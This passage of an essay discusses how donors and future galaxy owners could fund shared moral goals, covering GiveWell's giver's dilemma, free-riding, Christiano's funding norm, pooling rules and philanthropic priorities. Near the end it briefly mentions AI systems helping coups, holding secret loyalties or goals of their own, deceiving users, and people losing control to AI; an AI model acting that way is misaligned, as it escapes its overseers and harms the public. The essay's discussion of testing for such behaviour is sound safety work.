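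On these numbers, agreeing on the single best life is far worse than not cooperating at all, because a million selfish owners produce a million different kinds of life. The example exaggerates the effect, since the owners are all human and their self-sims would have a lot in common. Returns also start to diminish much later in the version MacAskill favours. But the example shows that a shared goal can go wrong by being too uniform, not just by being mistaken.

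MacAskill argues for the value of variety partly by appealing to what people want for themselves. He thinks most people would rather have many wonderful experiences than repeat the best one forever, even if they could never get bored. In the comments on Forethought's forum post, Paolo Lammens replies that we can't really imagine never getting bored. If the repeated lives are just as good for the people living them, then we have already counted any harm from monotony, and preferring variety counts it twice. A reader of Forethought's shorter summary asks why value should have a ceiling, when it could keep rising ever more slowly.

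Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes the map of experiences because MacAskill fitted it to moral intuitions rather than to independent facts. He says openly that he chose the mathematical structure to produce the results he wants. This makes the view a weak guide to disputed cases, because owners with different intuitions could draw different maps and would have only those intuitions to judge which was right.

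MacAskill considers the handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. If the badness of suffering saturates too, then once a vast number of people have been tortured in some way, torturing another trillion in the same way makes the world almost no worse. A coalition bent on punishment would do little further harm by continuing, and an extorter would do almost none by carrying out his threat. Tobias Häberli objects in the forum discussion that torture is just as bad for the victim when others have suffered the same thing. MacAskill could instead let the badness of suffering grow without limit, but then even a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh any amount of happiness.

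## Donors who share a goal: what follows for philanthropy

Even donors who agree on a good goal and have already set money aside for it can fail to fund it. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, explains how. Suppose Alice and Bob are each willing to fill the same gap in a charity's budget alone. If Alice learns that Bob plans to give, she can leave the gap to him and support something else. Bob can do the same, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait.

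### Waiting for the other donor

Say the charity needs $1 million and can't use more. Each donor has $1 million to give, and values a dollar for this charity at 1, a dollar for their own second choice at 0.8, and a dollar for the other's second choice at nothing. The table gives Alice's result first, in millions:

| | Bob fills the gap | Bob gives to his second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice fills the gap | 1, 1 | 1, 1.8 |
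| Alice gives to her second choice | 1.8, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Unlike a galaxy owner, each donor would rather pay for the shared good than have nobody pay, but each does best if the other pays. If neither can predict what the other will do, each may end up paying with a 20 percent chance, and neither would gain by changing that chance. The charity then gets nothing 64 percent of the time. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes the same outcome, in which both donors fund their second favourites and their shared favourite gets nothing.

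Karnofsky's ideal is for Alice and Bob to be honest with each other and pay half each. Both then get 1.4, because each has half a million dollars left for a second choice. Nobody has to enforce this agreement, because once Bob has paid half and won't pay more, Alice does best by paying the rest. But the same is true if Bob pays only a tenth, so each donor would like to seem less willing to pay than the other. If everyone expects an even split, they have less reason to pretend.

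A reader, Michelle Hutchinson, hoped donors would cooperate more closely. If Alice and Bob have similar values and trust each other's judgement, one could fund the charity while both look for the best use of the other donor's money.

GiveWell faced a larger version of the problem with Good Ventures, a foundation it advises, which expected to give a little more that year than all the individual donors combined. If Good Ventures waited until everyone else had given, it could bring each charity exactly up to GiveWell's target. Someone who gave $1,000 to a favourite charity would then add nothing to its total, because Good Ventures would give that charity $1,000 less. So Good Ventures announced its grants before most people gave. GiveWell also chose not to publish frequent updates on how much each charity had raised.

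Another donor privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million well, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had asked other donors for $1 million less, SCI would have received $6.3 million in total, and the gift would have added nothing. If the donor had kept quiet and given last, SCI would have received $7.3 million. They agreed on $6.8 million, halfway between those two totals.

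One reader considered averaging the two sides' ideal totals, weighted by how much money each side controlled. He noticed that this rule would let a donor with $1 million who wanted SCI to have $25 million raise the target by $4.35 million. GiveWell's midpoint depends on the size of the gift, so it gives donors less reason to exaggerate their ideal total.

Splitting can also fail gradually, as *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out. Suppose a large donor pays half of a charity's gap each year, and any part that nobody fills carries over. A small donor who gives $1 now shrinks next year's gap by $1. The large donor then gives 50 cents less next year, 25 cents less the year after, and so on, until the small donor's dollar has added almost nothing. GiveWell expected such effects to be weak in practice because charities' circumstances change a lot from year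 to year.

In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objected that splitting treats small donors as opponents before they have done anything uncooperative. He also thought Good Ventures's fair share should reflect how much more money it had than they did.

### Is it free-riding to fund neglected causes?

Alice and Bob have the same favourite charity, but donors with different favourites may all neglect something that each of them values. Scott Behmer made this argument in *Effective altruism and free riding* (2020), an essay about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good.

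In one example, two donors, a utilitarian and an environmentalist, have $1,000 each. The utilitarian thinks a dollar does 50 percent more good in AI safety research than in work on climate change, and the environmentalist thinks the same of local conservation. Each cares almost nothing about the other's favourite cause. If each funds their own favourite, each gets as much value as from $1,500 of climate work. If both fund climate work, each gets $2,000 worth, a third more.

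If a third donor joins them, in the same position but with research on ageing as a favourite cause, the three can together fund $3,000 of climate work. Each is then twice as well off as when they act separately. The essay puts this gain at 50 percent, apparently by comparing $3,000 with the $2,000 that two donors could fund. None of these donors is selfish, but their favourite causes play the same part as the galaxy owners' self-sims.

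Effective altruists often favour neglected causes, because the first dollars spent on a problem usually do more good than later ones. Governments and many other groups already spend heavily on climate change, so the movement has mostly put its money elsewhere. Behmer calls this free-riding, because effective altruists also want a stable climate but leave others to pay for it. He doesn't claim they are wrong to do so. Free-riding may be the best anyone can do if nobody else cooperates.

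One reader replied that the example depends on the causes being almost equally good. If each donor thought their favourite was ten times as good as climate work, a group of two or four donors would lose by switching. Behmer answered that when returns diminish, donors who value the causes differently can almost always gain something by cooperating. But the gain may be small. Suppose returns are logarithmic and each of the two donors gives their favourite ten times the weight of climate work. Acting separately, they give climate work $95 in total. Under the best equal agreement they give it $182, but each donor gains only as much as they would if both had 1.7 percent more money to donate.

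Donors who disagree this strongly might both do better if they agreed to spend less on winning converts. If the utilitarian persuades a conservation donor to switch to AI safety, the environmentalist suffers a serious loss, and the utilitarian suffers one if a donor switches the other way.

Another reader asked whom effective altruists would be cooperating with, since "the climate change movement" can't notice a donation and decide to give something in return. Behmer worried more that if effective altruism succeeds, other people may copy its methods and move their money from shared problems to things that only they value, such as spreading their religion. *A public choice take on effective altruism* similarly argues that the movement's own growth creates a problem, because looking for the best use of the next dollar works well for a small group, but a large group's donations change how neglected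 a cause is.

A commenter from 80,000 Hours suggested working out how the whole world would divide its efforts if it took everyone's values into account, then funding the causes furthest short of their share. This might support much the same causes as before, because most people want less poverty and a lower risk of extinction. Behmer thought that would be a convenient coincidence for a movement with such unusual values. He also noted that animals and future people have no money to contribute, so a deal among donors would count them only as much as the donors cared about them. The commenter thought the neglect of future generations mattered more than gains from cooperation, so was less interested in a plan that left them out.

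Someone else argued that most donors don't have different values, and would support the same causes as effective altruists if they thought more carefully. Behmer doubted this, because effective altruists have thought about these questions at length and still disagree with each other.

Samuelson's condition shows when leaving a crowded cause is harmful free-riding. Suppose the people who care about the climate would together give up at most 80 cents for another dollar of climate work. Then the cause already has enough money, and a donor who goes elsewhere does no harm by the group's own standards. If they would together give up to $3, the donor is leaving a worthwhile good underfunded. A donor can't tell which is true just from how much others already spend.

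### A hundred times what 1 percent more is worth

Donors who want to do their part need some idea of how much to give. Christiano's 2020 norm is that you should give a public good 100 times what a 1 percent increase in its funding would be worth to you. For example, if 1 percent more funding for Wikipedia would be worth 10 cents a year to you, you should give it $10 a year.

To see why this works, let *F* be the good's total funding and MBᵢ be what one more dollar of funding is worth to person *i*. One percent more funding is 0.01*F* dollars, which is worth about 0.01*F* × MBᵢ to that person. Multiplying by 100 gives the person's gift:

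gᵢ = F × MBᵢ

All the gifts together make up the total funding, so

F = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ = F × (MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ)

If *F* is greater than zero, we can divide both sides by it, and the marginal benefits must add up to 1. This equals the marginal cost of a dollar of funding, so Samuelson's condition holds and the good gets the efficient amount.

Suppose a thousand people each value *F* dollars of funding at 50 ln *F* dollars. An extra dollar of funding is then worth 50/*F* dollars to each of them. When they act separately, they stop giving once that value falls to $1, so total funding is only $50. Under the norm, each person gives *F* × 50/*F* = $50, so total funding is $50,000.

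The norm doesn't remove the temptation to free-ride. A person who gives nothing saves $50 and loses only about 5 cents' worth of the good. The norm is also hard to enforce, because nobody can check what 1 percent more funding is worth to someone else. But Christiano showed that dishonest newcomers can't make the people who follow the norm worse off. Newcomers who hide their interest in the good contribute nothing but don't reduce its funding, and those who exaggerate it have to pay more.

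His proof assumes that the sums are small enough for each dollar to matter equally to a donor, that nobody dislikes the good, and that each extra dollar spent on the good adds less than the one before. The norm can therefore fail for a dike that is useless until it is six feet high, or for a good that some people consider harmful.

The galaxy owners' returns don't diminish, so no amount of consensium satisfies Samuelson's condition, but the norm can still lead them to the right result. If one galaxy of consensium already exists, 1 percent more is worth a 100,000th of a galaxy of self-sims to each owner, so each should give a thousandth of a galaxy. A million such gifts make 1,000 galaxies of consensium. When the owners repeat the calculation with this new total, each should give a whole galaxy. With only 100 owners, repeating the calculation would shrink the gifts towards nothing. That is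 also the right result, because 100 owners are too few to gain from a deal. But if no consensium exists yet, 1 percent more of it is worth nothing, so owners who follow the norm never start giving.

One reader said he had no idea how to estimate what 1 percent more funding would be worth to him. Christiano replied that anyone deciding how much to give has to estimate the effect of more funding somehow. To save time, he planned to pick one of the public goods he benefited from at random, research it, and give it a correspondingly larger amount. For example, someone who would otherwise give about $10 to each of ten goods could give $100 to one chosen at random.

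People find it even harder to estimate how much they value moral public goods, because they don't use these goods and have to ask what they would give up for slightly more of them. Forethought also doubts that social norms could get people to fund such goods on a large scale. Social pressure works best in communities of hundreds or perhaps thousands of people, and it may favour arbitrary goals. Norms are also hard to renegotiate when the expected contribution is too high or the punishment too harsh.

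### Pooling donations

Donors could put their money into a common pool and let a rule divide it, instead of each working out a fair share. Italy lets taxpayers direct 0.5 percent of their income tax to a non-profit organisation. In 2017 more than 10 million people did so, directing over €300 million in total. But each person can name only one organisation. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, point out that many would presumably be happy to support several. If they could list them all, a rule might divide the money in a way that everyone preferred.

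Suppose three people give $100 each. Two accept only charity A, and the third accepts only charity B. If we measure each person's benefit by the money that goes to charities they accept, total benefit is largest when all $300 goes to A. The third person would then have no reason to join the pool. The Nash product rule chooses the division with the highest product of benefits instead of the highest sum. Here it maximizes *a* × *a* × *b*, where *a* and *b* are the amounts that go to A and B, so A gets $200 and B gets $100. When people give different amounts, the rule raises each person's benefit to the power of their gift before multiplying.

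For the utilitarian and the environmentalist, the rule would put all $2,000 into climate work, because 2,000 × 2,000 is greater than 1,500 × 1,500. If each thought their favourite was ten times as good as climate work, the rule would fund the two favourites instead.

Brandl and colleagues prove that there is no other division of the money that everyone would prefer to the rule's, and that the rule spends each person's money only on projects that person accepts. When someone gives another dollar, funding for projects they accept rises by at least a dollar. Brandl and colleagues know of no other efficient rule that guarantees this for any number of projects.

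People can still gain by lying about their preferences under this rule. Suppose the third person also likes A, but only half as much as B, so a dollar for A is worth 1 to him and a dollar for B is worth 2. If he says he likes A, it gets all $300, which is worth 300 to him. If he claims to reject A, it gets $200 and B gets $100, which is worth 200 + 2 × 100 = 400 to him. According to an earlier theorem that Brandl and colleagues cite, every efficient rule has this weakness unless it lets one person decide everything.

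Unlike quadratic funding, the Nash product rule needs no outside matching fund, but it is designed for money that people have already decided to give away. A galaxy owner would therefore still do better to keep her galaxy out of the pool while the others made consensium. The rule is more useful to foundations, which have to spend their money on some good cause. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, asked academics for ways to combine its staff members' views and coordinate its giving with other foundations.

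### What philanthropists might fund

Philanthropists can't pay for a million galaxies of consensium, but they might affect who will own the galaxies and whether the owners can act together.

Some of these donors will have a lot of money. Anthropic, an AI company, listed its shares in November 2026. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity in it, worth about $150 billion, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* (2026), which draws on reporting by *Fortune*. That is about three times what the world's billionaires now give away in a year. But the founders can revoke their pledges, and they haven't settled who will receive the money or when.

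Anthropic is also committing 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the fund, the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' gifts would together devote roughly 20 percent of the company's shares to public purposes. In Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but warned technology founders not to assume that they will be wise philanthropists.

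**Preventing seizures of power.** Taylor estimates that joint funding would be much less likely to be worthwhile if a takeover left only ten people in charge. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, testing them for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. This work is valuable even if the argument about moral public goods is wrong, since most people have other reasons to oppose a coup. The main doubt is whether particular measures would help. For example, a joint international project to build advanced AI could stop one country from dominating the others, but it would also create a very powerful institution that someone might capture. MacAskill, who wrote the essay, expects many of its proposals to prove misguided or even harmful.

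He notes that many people already work to prevent autocracy but often neglect the ways AI could make it more likely. In late 2026, Forethought published research on extreme concentrations of power and on weak points in military AI command.

**Public institutions that can fund shared goals.** If the first people to reach distant galaxies own them outright, later governments may be unable to tax them. Nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and MacAskill suggests that new space laws could require international agreement before anyone claims them. He thinks this requirement might meet little resistance now. He also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than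 the United States to join.

The main doubt is whether a government strong enough to tax galaxies would use the money well. Officials are also hard to interest in the problem, because they presumably think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next few decades. Anthropic's fund could support research on these questions but not a campaign for new laws, since it will not pay for lobbying or political giving, according to *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026).

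Researchers could test new voluntary contracts on today's donors, long before people own galaxies, and a good contract would reduce the need for a powerful government. The main doubt is whether any scheme can work for very large groups, given the theorems about private values and voluntary participation. Those theorems mostly don't cover repeated arrangements, so these are probably a better subject for research than another one-time contract. Gitcoin's quadratic funding pays for software rather than research on better mechanisms.

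**Research on ECL** might influence even a sole ruler, and it should be cheap because it needs little more than a few philosophers and mathematicians. The main doubt is whether research can settle how closely distant agents' choices are tied to ours. Selfish people may also be unwilling to act on such an unusual argument. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk, which has done some of this research, doesn't currently treat it as a priority.

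**Reflection on which goals deserve support.** If people will spend nearly everything on whatever goal they share, helping them choose a better one could do more good than making them slightly more generous. Philanthropists could fund population ethics, or AI advisers that challenge users' aims instead of flattering them. The main doubt is whether more thought would bring people closer to the right answer. Some of this reflection may also be impossible to hurry. In a November 2026 essay on how long humanity should reflect before making permanent choices, Forethought suggests that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming".

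Donors who fund moral reflection can easily end up funding one side of the debate. If a utilitarian pays to promote bliss and a rival pays to promote freedom, their efforts may cancel out, and both would do better to fund an inquiry whose results neither could control.

### Give now or save?

Money for these causes might achieve much more in a few years. In its podcast episode on saving, Forethought argues for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly speeds up AI research. By then a donor's investments might be worth far more, and AI workers could replace the skilled staff who are now hard to hire. AI workers could also make rapid progress in neglected subjects such as population ethics and social choice theory, which studies how groups should make decisions. That would weaken the case for paying people to do the same research today, unless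 donors need the results sooner.

MacAskill sees some risks in waiting. He worries that good philanthropy may depend on slow, real-world experience that no amount of AI labour can replace. Donors may also lose interest in their original goals, though they could guard against this by irrevocably giving their money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. He thinks small donors have much less reason to wait.

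In *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, a Forethought podcast episode from October 2026, MacAskill and Taylor discuss why wealthy donors should consider letting others direct much of their giving. If several donors chose the same foundation, they would no longer have to wait for one another to fill a funding gap. But fewer people would then control more money.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), from the funding platform Manifund, argues for giving sooner. In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5 percent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund suggests 30 to 50 percent. It points out that other donors who expect rapid progress in AI have already invested in it, so their money will grow too. A donor who gave $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding for a cause.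 If that donor waited until the money had grown to $10 billion, other donors might be giving a trillion dollars a year, and the donor's share would be about 1 percent.

Manifund also thinks new organisations need time to learn and earn trust, and that people should act while they can still influence what happens. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger quoted in the discussion of that post, argues that by the time the savings pay out, we will probably either have failed or have plenty of money for whatever work remains.

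Donors who want the same thing are not competing, though the comparison of shares treats them as if they were. If future donors are rich and care about consensium, they will fund it anyway, so money saved for it now will add little. Saving makes more sense for someone whose goal later donors are likely to ignore.

The best time to give also depends on the work being funded. Donors can help prevent a coup only before it happens, and a clause in a space treaty will be much harder to obtain once companies have claims to protect. Research on contracts or population ethics can wait longer, as long as people finish it before they divide up the galaxies.

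### Compared with spending on AI safety

The same money could instead pay for AI safety research. On MacAskill's illustrative numbers, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent would add 0.1 percent of the best future's value. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10 to 11 percent of the best future's value would add 0.8 percent. A dollar spent on improving the future would therefore do more good than a dollar spent on survival if it raised its percentage by more than an eighth as much.

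Nobody knows whether a grant today will change how voters use galaxies in a thousand years, and researchers can't test this the way they can test whether an AI system deceives its users. Joint funding also depends on AI safety, because people who have lost control to AI systems won't be able to tax themselves.

Some work serves both purposes. A test for secret loyalties can reveal both AI systems that serve a would-be dictator and those that pursue goals of their own. Strong security makes it harder for criminals or hostile governments to steal a dangerous model. Forethought adds that AI systems with good values could give us better advice if we stay in control, and might treat us better if we lose it.

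Leaving AI safety to governments works only if governments actually pay for it. A philanthropist might still do so because self-interest alone is enough to justify public spending on preventing catastrophes, but Behmer called this kind of reasoning free-riding.
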